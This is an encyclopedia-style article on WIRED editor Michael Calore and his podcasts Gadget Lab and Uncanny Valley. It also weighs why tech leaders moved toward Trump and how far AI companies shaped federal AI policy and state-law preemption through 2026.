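# Michael Calore on Silicon Valley's turn toward Trump and the politics of AI

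## Who Michael Calore is and what the two podcasts are

Michael Calore is an editor at WIRED, the American technology magazine and website, where he oversees coverage of consumer products and culture. He co-hosted the magazine's weekly podcast *Gadget Lab* with the WIRED writer Lauren Goode and then, from October 2024 to December 2025, its successor *Uncanny Valley*, a show about the people who hold power in Silicon Valley. Donald Trump returned to the presidency during the second show's run, and the show covered how prominent technology founders, executives and investors began moving toward him from Democratic or neutral positions around 2024. It also covered artificial intelligence companies' influence in Washington and their claims about their own products.

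### Career

Calore covered gadgets before he took up these subjects. In 2012, when he had been at WIRED for more than a decade, the conference SF MusicTech introduced him as the editor of product reviews on Wired.com. He had edited Webmonkey, the magazine's site for web developers, and had reported on browsers, web standards and social networks. Before that he covered snowboarding and skateboarding and worked in the music industry. He also recorded music as Solar Keys, the name later credited for the *Gadget Lab* theme tune.

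In January 2024 Katie Drummond, who has run WIRED since 2023, promoted Calore to Director, Consumer Tech & Culture. She put him in charge of all of WIRED's gear, culture and service coverage in the United States and Britain, according to her memo, reprinted in *Wired names Barrett its executive editor* (Roush, 2024). He had been a senior editor, according to DIARY directory's *WIRED USA announces editorial updates* (2024). His post was the first of three directorships, and Drummond filled the last that October by hiring Zoë Schiffer to lead business and industry coverage. The announcement, published in *Wired hires Schiffer as director of business and industry* (Roush, 2024), said Schiffer would join "Tim and Mike" in the newsroom's leadership. Tim is evidently Tim Marchman, whose department, rather than Calore's, handles WIRED's political reporting, along with science and security.

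Calore still held a senior post after he stopped hosting. The latest dated evidence of his position is from January 28, 2026, when the executive editor, Brian Barrett, told the staff that a new senior writer on the culture desk would report to Calore (Roush, 2026, *Wired hires Klee as senior writer*).

### From *Gadget Lab* to *Uncanny Valley*

The older show, WIRED's *Gadget Lab*, was a consumer guide that offered to sort the gadgets, apps and services worth knowing about from those fit for "the virtual trash bin". In a typical episode, Calore and Goode talked with a reporter about a subject the reporter had just covered, and everyone ended with a personal recommendation. Between August and October 2024 they covered Google's new phones, electric-car charging, heat pumps, the latest iPhone and Ring's doorbell cameras.

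Politics came up through the products the show covered. The Ring episode discussed the company's close relationship with the police, and an episode on encrypted messaging followed the arrest in France of Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram. Another, on AI startups, explained that because antitrust regulators were watching their acquisitions, large companies had started licensing a startup's technology and hiring its best people instead of buying the company. In 2023, after the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had ranked the danger of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the hosts asked the reporter Will Knight how dangerous it really was, in WIRED's *AI Won't Wipe Out Humanity (Yet)*.

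*Gadget Lab* ended on October 17, 2024 with an episode about collars that guess what a pet is thinking. WIRED told subscribers that the show was ending "at least in its current form" and that Calore and Goode would return with a third host, a new title and a new angle. WIRED kept the same feed for the new show, *Uncanny Valley*, so existing subscribers received it automatically. A trailer on October 24 described its subject as the people, power and influence of Silicon Valley. The first full episode, about Mark Zuckerberg's clothes, came out on October 31, five days before the presidential election, with Schiffer as the third host.

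That choice was fairly typical. WIRED's *Uncanny Valley* put out twenty Thursday episodes of its own between then and April 3, 2025, counting one re-run. Only three of their descriptions mention the Trump administration or DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting effort first led by Elon Musk. Other episodes covered office attendance, life extension, dating apps, robotaxis, or a single figure such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The hosts' subject was the habits and beliefs of rich technologists, and they discussed politics where it was relevant to that subject.

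From February 12, 2025, Drummond hosted a separate midweek update on harder political news, usually with a reporter or editor from another desk. All six of her episodes up to March 18 were about DOGE or Musk, and none of their descriptions mention Calore. WIRED then rearranged the hosts more than once. Early in 2025 it advertised Drummond for Tuesdays and the three original hosts for Thursdays. By the middle of the year, Drummond had swapped days with one of the original hosts, according to a podcast directory that still listed the show under its old title, WIRED's *Gadget Lab*.

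| Period | Earlier in the week | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 17, 2024 (*Gadget Lab*) | No episode | Calore and Goode, usually with a guest |
| From October 31, 2024 | No episode | Calore, Goode and Schiffer |
| From February 2025 | Drummond on the news | Calore, Goode and Schiffer |
| By mid-2025 | Schiffer on the news | Drummond, Calore and Goode |
| From January 22, 2026 | Drummond's long interviews | Schiffer, Barrett and Leah Feiger |

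On December 18, 2025, "Mike and Lauren" promised listeners some news in an episode that WIRED titled as the introduction of a new chapter. The description didn't reveal the news, but it listed the articles behind the conversation, including WIRED's report on technology executives praising Trump at a White House dinner. Five weeks later, Barrett and Feiger, WIRED's senior politics editor, joined Schiffer as the new co-hosts. Their first episode together covered Trump at Davos, the immigration agency ICE and technology companies' spending on the midterm elections, so the Thursday show had shifted considerably toward politics after Calore and Goode left.

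### Which views count as Calore's

Because many people speak on the same feed, a view counts as Calore's here only where he is on record with it under his own name. A judgment from an episode he co-hosted counts as the show's, including the Thursday episodes in 2025 when Drummond joined him and Goode. Episodes that Drummond or Schiffer led without him are not evidence of his opinions.

This account of both podcasts is based on episode descriptions and public reporting, not full transcripts. The descriptions often include a question without the answer given in the recording, as with the November 2024 episode "Is Silicon Valley Actually Libertarian?"

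The rule also leaves little that can be attributed to Calore himself. In the summaries from August 2024 to early April 2025, WIRED credited "Mike" by name with recommendations and nothing else of substance. He suggested riding in a driverless Waymo taxi to get an idea of what was coming, and a decoy camera for tenants whose landlords insist on a security camera. The *Uncanny Valley* summaries mostly name him only to point listeners to his social media account. These summaries are not enough evidence to attribute a theory of the realignment to Calore personally.

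### WIRED's stance and the quarrel over it

His employer, WIRED, has been far more outspoken. Its staff believe that technology journalism exists to hold the most powerful companies and people accountable for their decisions, according to Megan Greenwell, who interviewed Marchman for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Greenwell (2026) wrote in *No Fanboys Need Apply* that this approach had made WIRED unpopular with many people in technology, while the magazine gained more than 200,000 subscribers in a year.

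Drummond built a politics team of three reporters and two editors. The team broke much of the early news about DOGE, including the names of the young engineers Musk had placed in federal agencies. She said in WNYC Studios' *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America* that the tips came from civil servants who watched DOGE at work and from people around Musk. She told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that WIRED was not part of any resistance and was only reporting.

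Her other statements go further. In *WIRED for the Moment*, an interview with the media reporter Oliver Darcy (2025), she said that in earlier years the magazine had been a chronicler of the technology industry and "too often a champion". Its subject now, she said, was America's authoritarian turn, with the industry complicit in it. A reader can accept every fact in WIRED's reporting on DOGE and still reject that thesis about the country. She applied it to Calore's area too, arguing that a reporter could not cover consumer electronics without keeping track of tariffs. She also made a business case for original reporting, saying that language models can absorb and reproduce lifestyle articles but cannot replicate it, so subscribers will keep paying for it.

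Drummond made the fullest version of her argument on September 29, 2025, in PBS's *Trump 2.0 and the Allegiance of Tech Leaders*. The occasion was WIRED's special issue "All Hail the Technocracy", the first in the magazine's history devoted to politics, according to CBS News' *WIRED looks at future risks of tech influence*. She began by saying that technology executives had publicly denounced Trump's statements about immigrants around 2016, but now took turns complimenting him at dinner. She added that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had brought a custom-made statue with a gold base to the Oval Office.

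Drummond explained the change through a bargain that the investor Marc Andreessen has described, in which the industry would operate with little interference from Washington and in return champion the social values of the left. Executives believed the Biden administration had broken this bargain by going after monopolies and trying to police social media. Drummond thought hurt feelings also played a part. The executives saw Trump as a president who would regulate lightly, and AI was her main example of what they gained. In 2023 and 2024, executives such as Altman had publicly asked for regulation. In July 2025, the Trump administration promised light regulation in its AI Action Plan in order to beat China, and the same industry welcomed it.

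Drummond also pointed to costs that startups might bear. The administration had just put a $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. She expected the largest firms to negotiate exemptions while startups paid, though no firm had yet made such a deal.

Her interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, asked whether the shift was ideological or transactional. She replied that it depended on the executive, but that taken together it was opportunism, which had become its own ideology of profit at all costs. Her first point is useful because it allows for different motives in different people. But calling opportunism an ideology removes the distinction Sreenivasan was asking about, because no executive's behaviour could then show whether the motive was ideological or transactional.

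People in the industry also criticize WIRED. In March 2026, Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, wrote at length on X that he had read the magazine cover to cover as a student, but that it had sunk to "speciously-sourced gossip columns that feel like Gawker 2.0", a reference to the defunct gossip site. He proposed that someone who believed in technology should buy it. Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, agreed in *Trae Stephens Wants to Buy Wired. He's Right*, arguing that WIRED now treats Silicon Valley as a power to police when it should try to understand it as a frontier. Tan's example of good work is a 2011 WIRED article about a male contraceptive, which Stephens still remembered when the venture firm Founders Fund backed a company with a similar product.

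Tan's evidence is uneven. He objects that WIRED's list of the most dangerous people on the internet in 2025 included Musk, Trump and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir but not Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin, then concedes that it did include Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. He is right that a WIRED job advertisement used the phrase "tech oligarchs", which does show how the magazine frames its coverage. But his caption puts "oligarchs to cover adversarially" in quotation marks, and that phrase does not appear in the passage he reproduces. His most damaging example is that WIRED published and later withdrew work by a freelancer who turned out to be an AI-generated fake, but this has nothing to do with ideology.

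Both men also have an interest in the outcome, because WIRED writes about companies like theirs. Tan is open about wanting journalism that prepares the ground for investment.

In reply, Drummond told *The New York Times* that anyone who still did not understand why WIRED covers politics was "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot", a remark that Roush (2026) quoted in *How Drummond has remade Wired*. Dave Karpf, a scholar who has read through much of the magazine's archive, gave a longer answer in *If you still don't understand why Wired covers politics*. He agrees with Tan that WIRED has left its early optimism behind, but denies that the optimism was ever neutral. Under its founding editor, Louis Rossetto, from 1993 to 1997, WIRED admired business moguls and looked down on government and taxes, which Karpf counts as a political ideology like any other.

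Karpf also dates the turn earlier than the critics do. He says the magazine became confrontational under Nick Thompson, between 2017 and 2020, well before Drummond arrived. In those years it broke a series of stories about the big platforms, and technology billionaires began to dislike it. Karpf is a partisan of the present WIRED and insults its opponents freely, but his chronology does not depend on his taste. Calore was at the magazine by the early 2000s, when it was still boosterish, and worked there both before and after the change.

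The dates bear on a more serious charge, that the media pushed the technology industry toward Trump's movement. It came up in Drummond's interview with Newcomer, *WIRED's Editor on Elon, Trump & Silicon Valley's War on the Press* (2026). If critical coverage did drive some founders to the right, WIRED would be among the causes of the realignment it reports on. Karpf's chronology is consistent with that, since the hostile coverage came before the realignment. But the Biden administration's antitrust cases also came before it, and the order of events alone cannot separate their effects from those of the coverage.

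## Why tech leaders moved toward Trump

Between the 2024 election and the end of January 2025, Calore and his co-hosts made four episodes of *Uncanny Valley* that relate to the realignment, judging by WIRED's descriptions.

In "Is Silicon Valley Actually Libertarian?" (November 21, 2024), the hosts asked where the Valley got its libertarian reputation and whether the label fits anyone beyond a few high-profile founders and investors. The second question is a useful starting point because a change of heart among a few famous people is much smaller than a shift across the whole industry.

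"Musk Takes Washington" followed on January 9, 2025. Elon Musk was then preparing to lead DOGE with the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, and the hosts promised to examine "the Silicon Valley mindset behind it". The description doesn't mention what Musk's own companies might gain, but Drummond covered that in a February news update on DOGE's conflicts of interest.

"Zuck Ends Fact-Checking. What Could Go Wrong?" came out on January 23 and covered Meta's decision to drop its outside fact-checkers. The title implies that the decision would cause trouble, but the discussion was about the practical question of how anyone keeps order on a site with two billion daily users. The description does not mention Trump, although Mark Zuckerberg had attended his inauguration three days earlier.

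The last of the four, "The World According to Marc Andreessen" (January 30), was the most direct. The hosts asked how a major supporter of the Democrats had turned into a top Trump adviser "in such a short time". Andreessen describes a much slower change.

Ideas and personality explain a figure like Andreessen better than they explain the White House dinner of September 4, 2025, which was still on the reading list for Calore's farewell episode that December. Trump hosted 33 technology leaders, including Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, according to Smith (2025) in Fortune. Few of the guests had been known as libertarians or Trump supporters. They praised him while the industry was pushing for a hands-off approach to AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025).

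### Conviction and grievance

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also sits on Meta's board. In the Hoover Institution's *It's Morning Again in America*, recorded shortly before Trump's second inauguration, he said he supported Democrats for president from 1996 to 2016, except for "a brief detour" to Mitt Romney in 2012.

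He explains the change through what he calls "the Deal". Under it, founders could build companies, get rich, give the money to philanthropy and die admired. Washington left them alone at home and took their side in disputes abroad. In his version of the bargain, unlike Drummond's, the industry gave mostly philanthropy in exchange for its freedom.

Andreessen says the Deal started to unravel in 2013, when a generation of employees radicalized by the Iraq war and the financial crisis began pressing their companies to act on politics. He says he was present when social media companies first tried to define hate speech and misinformation, and he thinks those efforts led to political censorship. Trump still horrified him in 2016. His doubts had grown by 2018 or 2019, and the Biden years confirmed them.

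Later that month, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*), he called the system under Biden "soft authoritarianism". He meant heavy regulation, censorship and "debanking", the closing of people's bank accounts under official pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that he and his partner Ben Horowitz gave crypto, taxes and AI as their three main examples when they endorsed Trump in July 2024.

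His most serious complaint was about AI. In a *New York Times* interview that Mind Matters quoted, he said Biden officials had told him flatly not to fund AI startups. By his account, when he asked how they could possibly control the technology, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to mathematics or AI.

TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knows how the others in Andreessen's meetings with the Biden administration would remember them, and that Biden's published AI policy was milder than the one Andreessen recalled. Altman has also disputed the story, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. But Andreessen had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, before the meetings, so they can't have been the source of his views.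 The manifesto does show, though, that he held those views before he had to justify supporting Trump.

The best evidence that some tech leaders backed Trump out of conviction is that they took a risk. Andreessen and Horowitz declared for him nearly four months before the vote, when he could easily have lost. David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, said at the time that many of his peers supported Trump but were afraid to admit it. The writer George Packer recounted this in Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA*. Sacks held a fundraiser at his San Francisco house on June 6, 2024, partly to make such support respectable, and raised about $12 million.

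This explanation fits Sacks less well than it fits Andreessen. Sacks called the January 2021 attack on the Capitol an insurrection and said it had finished Trump in national politics. He preferred Ron DeSantis for the 2024 nomination before he came to support Trump.

Andreessen's own theory of his peers also complicates the view that tech leaders sincerely came to support Trump. He told Fridman that most people, and perhaps high-status people above all, "just go along" with the beliefs around them. If he is right, his own sincerity is poor evidence that the others were sincere. The executives who praised Trump in 2025 may have been conforming again, to a different consensus.

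### Business interest

The investors Andreessen and Horowitz openly gave a business motive for their political work. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), they wrote that bad government policy was now the greatest threat to startups, and that their firm's political work was entirely about defending startups. Horowitz then told listeners that "the future of our business" was at stake, as were the futures of technology and America, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). An investor can sincerely believe that what helps his companies helps the country, so it is very hard to separate these two men's business interests from their convictions.

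Under Biden, the industry faced Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers, and Gary Gensler at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pursued crypto companies. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, argued that the administration was only trying to treat technology as an ordinary industry, and that tech leaders were outraged because they consider themselves special. Packer gives a similar account, in which leaders used to a free hand were being pushed by both regulators and their own younger staff, and resented the challenge to their control of the business.

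The benefits of backing Trump are easiest to see in crypto. Packer said that within about six months of taking office, Trump had pardoned convicted crypto executives, ended investigations of crypto firms with ties to his own businesses and disbanded the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team. Trump also backed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is meant to stay constant. Many Democrats voted for that law too, so it was not purely a reward to donors.

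Support for DOGE can be read as conviction or as self-interest. Musk reposted an old clip of the economist Milton Friedman going through the cabinet departments one by one and proposing to abolish most of them. Andreessen argued that recent Supreme Court rulings obliged the president to stop agencies from doing things Congress had never authorized. Both men sound sincere, but Andreessen also mentioned that a partner at his firm was about to run the federal personnel office, and a company owner who helps decide which regulators survive has an obvious stake in the decision.

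The largest companies wanted contracts, merger approvals, tariff relief and help against foreign governments. Zuckerberg said publicly that he wanted Washington to defend American technology companies abroad and was optimistic that Trump would.

### Fear of punishment

Zuckerberg also had reason to be afraid. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump had threatened to jail him for life, and that Meta still gave $1 million to the inauguration. NOTUS's *These Corporations Fought Trump in His First Term and Gave Big* reports that many other donors had sharply criticized Trump in his first term, so they knew from experience how he treated critics.

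Rachael Myrow, a senior editor at the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, said tech leaders had moved "from resistance to deference" since Trump's first term. In KQED's *What Big Tech Sees in Donald Trump* (2025), she said they hoped to profit, or at least to keep Trump from seeing them as enemies. She counted Andreessen among the libertarians and Zuckerberg among those who defer to whoever holds power.

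Unlike the other explanations, fear accounts for how many companies gave at once. An executive who expects no favors may still not want to be the only one who didn't donate. But $1 million was less than a millionth of Meta's market value at the time, so it would also have been a cheap way to buy goodwill.

Meta's decision to end fact-checking fits all three explanations equally well, and Zuckerberg gave up so little by making it that we can't infer his motive. Andreessen saw it as part of a broader change in which people felt freer to say what they thought. It also pleased Trump, who as incoming president could help or hurt Meta, and Meta announced it after Zuckerberg had met him in Florida. Asked whether the meeting and the announcement were connected, Myrow said "yes and no", because in her view Meta's moderation had never worked.

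### The inauguration money

The three explanations are easier to tell apart when Trump does something that hurts the companies. An executive who backed Trump out of conviction should object as loudly as he did to Biden when Trump breaks the principle that won him over. One acting out of self-interest should lobby for a change or an exemption, and keep supporting Trump only while the gains exceed the losses. One acting out of fear should comply and keep praising Trump even at a loss.

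Donations are a weaker test, but their dates are known. The July version of the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) lists a total of $246.8 million, or $240.6 million after refunds. Trump's first inauguration raised $107 million, according to The American Bazaar (2025). Weiss (2025) added up the crypto industry's share for Fortune.

| Donor | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
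| Sam Altman, personally | $1 million, on December 13, 2024 | Trump Vance Inaugural Committee |
| Amazon | $1 million, on December 23, 2024 | Trump Vance Inaugural Committee |
| Anthropic | $50,000, on January 8, 2025 | Trump Vance Inaugural Committee |
| Meta | $1 million | Fortune |
| Crypto firms and their leaders | $18 million together | Weiss |

Some of these figures are probably too low. Amazon and Microsoft later told Congress that they had given more than the committee disclosed, according to NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump's Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed*.

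All of this money arrived after Trump had won, so it doesn't show that the donors wanted him to win. A list of 17 backers that Sacks posted in July 2024, which Fortune reprinted, is better evidence of who did. The list is mostly investors and crypto founders, plus Musk, and does not include Altman, Zuckerberg or Apple's Tim Cook. The heads of most of the big companies came to Trump only after he had won, as one would expect if they acted out of self-interest or fear.

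According to GZERO Media's *AI companies splash the cash around for Trump's inauguration fund*, Biden took no money from technology companies for his 2021 inauguration, so their absence that year was his choice. Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all given to earlier inaugurations. Meta never had, so its gift to Trump's fund is stronger evidence of a change than theirs.

Anthropic is the most surprising name on the committee's list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post he later deleted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. It's hard to read his company's $50,000 as a sign of belief in Trump.

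### When Trump's policy hurt the companies

The clearest test came in 2026, when the administration turned toward overseeing AI. Packer said that in May the White House was considering whether to make AI companies share their safety-test results with the government, a Biden policy that Trump had scrapped. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, helped persuade Trump not to sign an order setting up government testing of advanced models. Their lobbying fits self-interest better than fear, at least for these two, since frightened people don't usually lobby a president to drop his own plan. However, they had unusual standing because both sit on Trump's science and technology council.

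Altman reacted differently to government scrutiny. In July he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). In September he called the government's voluntary review of another model a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He was speaking on stage with Trump's commerce secretary, a setting that discourages candor. But he had asked for regulation in 2023, so his acceptance might be sincere.

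Andreessen doesn't have that excuse, because he had named government control of AI as a reason to leave the Democrats. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* called Trump's plan a worse version of Biden's. Its companion piece, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, concluded that Andreessen and Horowitz had wanted access and power all along. Its best evidence is their 2024 endorsement podcast, in which they complained at length that Biden and some of his agency heads wouldn't meet them.

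That goes too far. A man can be sincere about a policy and also resent being ignored, and a president's broken promise doesn't prove that the people who trusted him were lying. It would count against Andreessen if he stayed silent about a Trump policy that he would have attacked under Biden.

Sacks failed a similar test, though he was still a government official at the time. In March 2026, when a 2024 video of Andreessen attacking Biden's plans to centralize AI was circulating again, Sacks endorsed it and added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic, according to *Trump AI czar Sacks blasts Biden ties* (2026) by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America. That same weekend the administration was blacklisting Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Someone who opposed government control of AI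 companies on principle would have had to oppose the blacklisting too.

The Anthropic case shows that fear of Trump was reasonable, but also that criticizing him had not been enough to lose the company its Pentagon work. Amodei was one of Trump's harshest critics in the industry, yet Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network until its dispute with the government, KEYT reported. The government punished the company after it refused terms that would have let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes.

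OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal within hours of the blacklisting and said it had secured the same restrictions by other means, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Its actions are consistent with either pursuing a contract or reacting to its rival's loss of one.

Some leaders did keep their distance. Marc Benioff of Salesforce, whom Myrow called a "dyed in the wool" liberal, went to Davos during inauguration week. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, a frequent target of Trump's, urged his peers to speak up in a January 2026 interview with Drummond, which suggests he thought many of them were holding back. Musk broke with Trump altogether and missed the White House dinner, although he said he had been invited (Crouse, 2025, *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia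 also missed the dinner, but he sits on the same council as Sacks and Zuckerberg, so his absence is weak evidence of protest.

### Executives and employees

Very little of this describes the people who work for these companies. Andreessen told Fridman that "90 to 99%" of political donations in Silicon Valley go to one side, meaning the Democrats, and that the Valley has voted overwhelmingly Democratic for as long as he has been there. He gave no source, and the figure describes the years before the 2024 election, when he saw San Francisco move noticeably to the right. Still, he was conceding a point against his own case, since he had good reason to claim a broader movement.

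He was describing a change among the top 1,000 or 10,000 founders, executives, engineers and investors. He had no numbers for this group, only a feel for what people were saying.

Even at that level, some of the money went to Democrats. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who joined Anthropic's board in 2025, had given them more than $20 million, and Amodei had given over $214,000, according to the Washington Examiner. Andreessen and Packer both describe employees as part of what drove their bosses to the right. Those employees had been arguing with their bosses, but the bosses decide whether a company donates to an inauguration.

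## How far AI companies shape federal policy

While Congress and the White House fought over state AI laws in 2025, Calore's episodes mostly covered other subjects. WIRED's descriptions of the Thursday shows from July 10 to September 4, and from October 2 to 23, never mention lobbying, state AI laws or the AI Action Plan. Calore and Goode discussed brain implants the week Trump published that plan. On other Thursdays, the hosts covered the price of chatbot subscriptions, AI gambling agents and Goode's attempt to become a programmer by having AI write the code.

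A few episodes came closer to this question. In April WIRED's hosts discussed how Trump's tariffs would change the technology industry, and in August they asked what Palantir, a contractor for ICE and the Defense Department, does. On October 16 Calore talked with two colleagues about far-right influencers who had targeted a historian, and about "what responsibility tech companies carry". A week later, in WIRED's *How Data Centers Actually Work* (2025), he and Goode asked the reporter Molly Taft about "the different industry interests at stake". The summary doesn't name those interests, so it doesn't show that Calore thought AI companies had captured federal policy.

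WIRED also ended many episode descriptions by promising analysis of "the influence of Silicon Valley on the Trump administration". It used the same line for an episode on dating apps, so the line is a general advertisement for the feed and doesn't indicate what the hosts discussed.

The episode that addressed the question directly was WIRED's *Is Silicon Valley Losing Its Influence on D.C?* (July 25, 2025), which was not Calore's. In it, Schiffer and the reporter Jake Lahut discussed the new AI plan and "some major changes" in the industry's relationship with Washington. The title's question was fair at the time, because the industry had lost badly in the Senate that month before getting a plan it liked from the White House.

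### The argument for deregulation

Supporters of deregulation argue first that a rule that slows American developers doesn't make the world safer, because Chinese developers won't follow it and will catch up. Trump's order of January 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

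AI companies also want one national rule. A company that offers the same chatbot in every state may end up building it to meet the strictest state's law, and that state's legislature then sets policy for people who never voted for it. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wants Congress to set the standard. The institute would keep protections such as child safety and transparency but get rid of what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates", a reference to Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems.

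The last argument is that fifty sets of state rules hurt small firms more than large ones, because a company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand. The law firm Fenwick, in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, described Trump's later order against state laws as an attempt to make things easier for AI startups. Andreessen and Horowitz had made startups the centre of their own political case.

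This is a good objection to a law that covers everyone, but several of the disputed laws are narrower. For example, the main duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The administration has not applied the China argument consistently. In August 2025 Schiffer and a colleague discussed why Trump had reversed himself on letting Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That may be right, but the chips also help those developers compete, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling them.

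### The argument that the industry writes its own rules

Critics answer that the industry has asked for state rules to be removed without waiting for a national one. The moratorium that House Republicans proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without replacing their laws with a federal safety standard. A company that wants no binding rules would prefer this to a single national rule.

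They can also point to who wrote the policy. In the January order, Trump chose three officials to lead work on the AI Action Plan. One was David Sacks, by then his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, who could shape the policy directly instead of lobbying for it.

Other executives also had plenty of access. A photograph published by KQED shows technology leaders at the first lady's meeting of a task force on AI education on the day of the White House dinner in September 2025. Three months later, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025) noted that the industry had been lobbying for the order.

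None of this settles whether access shapes policy. A company may get what it asked for because it asked, or because the president already agreed. The only decisions that can distinguish these explanations are those that changed after a company intervened and those the administration would otherwise have had no reason to make.

### From the January order to the December order

Trump's first step on AI policy is weak evidence of company influence. He revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office and signed his own three days later. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan.

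The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order. Technology donors may have helped get that promise included, but it also suited a party that opposed most of Biden's regulations.

The companies next tried Congress, and failed. House Republicans put the moratorium into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the tax and spending bill that was Trump's main legislation of the year. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Frazier, Rozenshtein and their guests discussed this "overwhelming defeat" the next day in *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames* (2025).

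Slate's *How A.I. Lost (and Won) the Big Beautiful Debate* concluded that plenty of support for the industry survived in the bill, and CSIS's *AI in the “Big Beautiful Bill” and Safety Concerns* covered the bill's AI spending across the executive branch. Senators were willing to spend money on AI but almost unanimously refused to stop their own states from regulating it. The companies lost that vote by 98, which would not have happened if they had captured Congress.

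The White House took up the idea three weeks later in a milder form. The House had proposed an outright ban on state AI rules. In the AI Action Plan, Trump's advisers instead recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws".

Trump went further on December 11, a week before Calore's farewell episode, by signing an executive order against state AI laws. Another moratorium proposal had just failed in Congress, according to Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws by decree, so Trump tried to pressure states to drop them. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous.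 States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money.

He also asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a law for Congress that would override state rules. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists what he wanted exempted, including child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a state's child-safety law.

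The December order is much better evidence of industry influence than the January one. Congress had refused to block state laws, and the president then tried to get much of the same result by executive order. Public demand doesn't explain that persistence. Trump had wanted light regulation from the start, which might explain it, but the industry had asked for this particular remedy, and a former investor was helping to prepare the legislation.

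Other decisions in 2025 went against companies that had courted Trump. The tariffs and the H-1B visa fee raised their costs. In April, Trump's Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, although Zuckerberg had donated to the inauguration and dropped the fact-checkers. Meta won in court that November, but Zuckerberg's access had not been enough to get the case dropped.

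The companies also changed to suit the government. Google, Meta and OpenAI once had policies against using their AI in weapons. KQED (2025) reported that by September 2025 large technology companies had embraced military and surveillance work, largely because the contracts were lucrative. Such contracts can give a company influence over the government, but the government can also take them away.

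### Money and the midterms

Everything from here on happened after Calore stopped hosting in December 2025, and WIRED's later episodes on it are not evidence of his views.

Election spending is easier to follow than private conversations. Super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections but can't give to candidates, must report to the Federal Election Commission. Companies report to Congress what they pay lobbyists and which subjects those lobbyists raise. Neither set of filings shows whether the money changed an official's decision.

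*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that AI groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms by the end of September 2026. One of the largest, Leading the Future, was backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the groups met opposition in both parties and changed tactics before the vote.

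Molly White, a critic of the crypto and AI industries, runs the fullest tracker of their election spending. She counts the two together, so her figures overstate what AI companies spent alone.

| Crypto and AI super PACs, 2026 midterms | Result |
|---|---|
| Total spending | $250 million |
| Competitive races called by November 4 | 12, of which their side lost 9 |
| Spent on the losing side of those 12 | $74.7 million |
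| Spent on the winning side of those 12 | $28.3 million |

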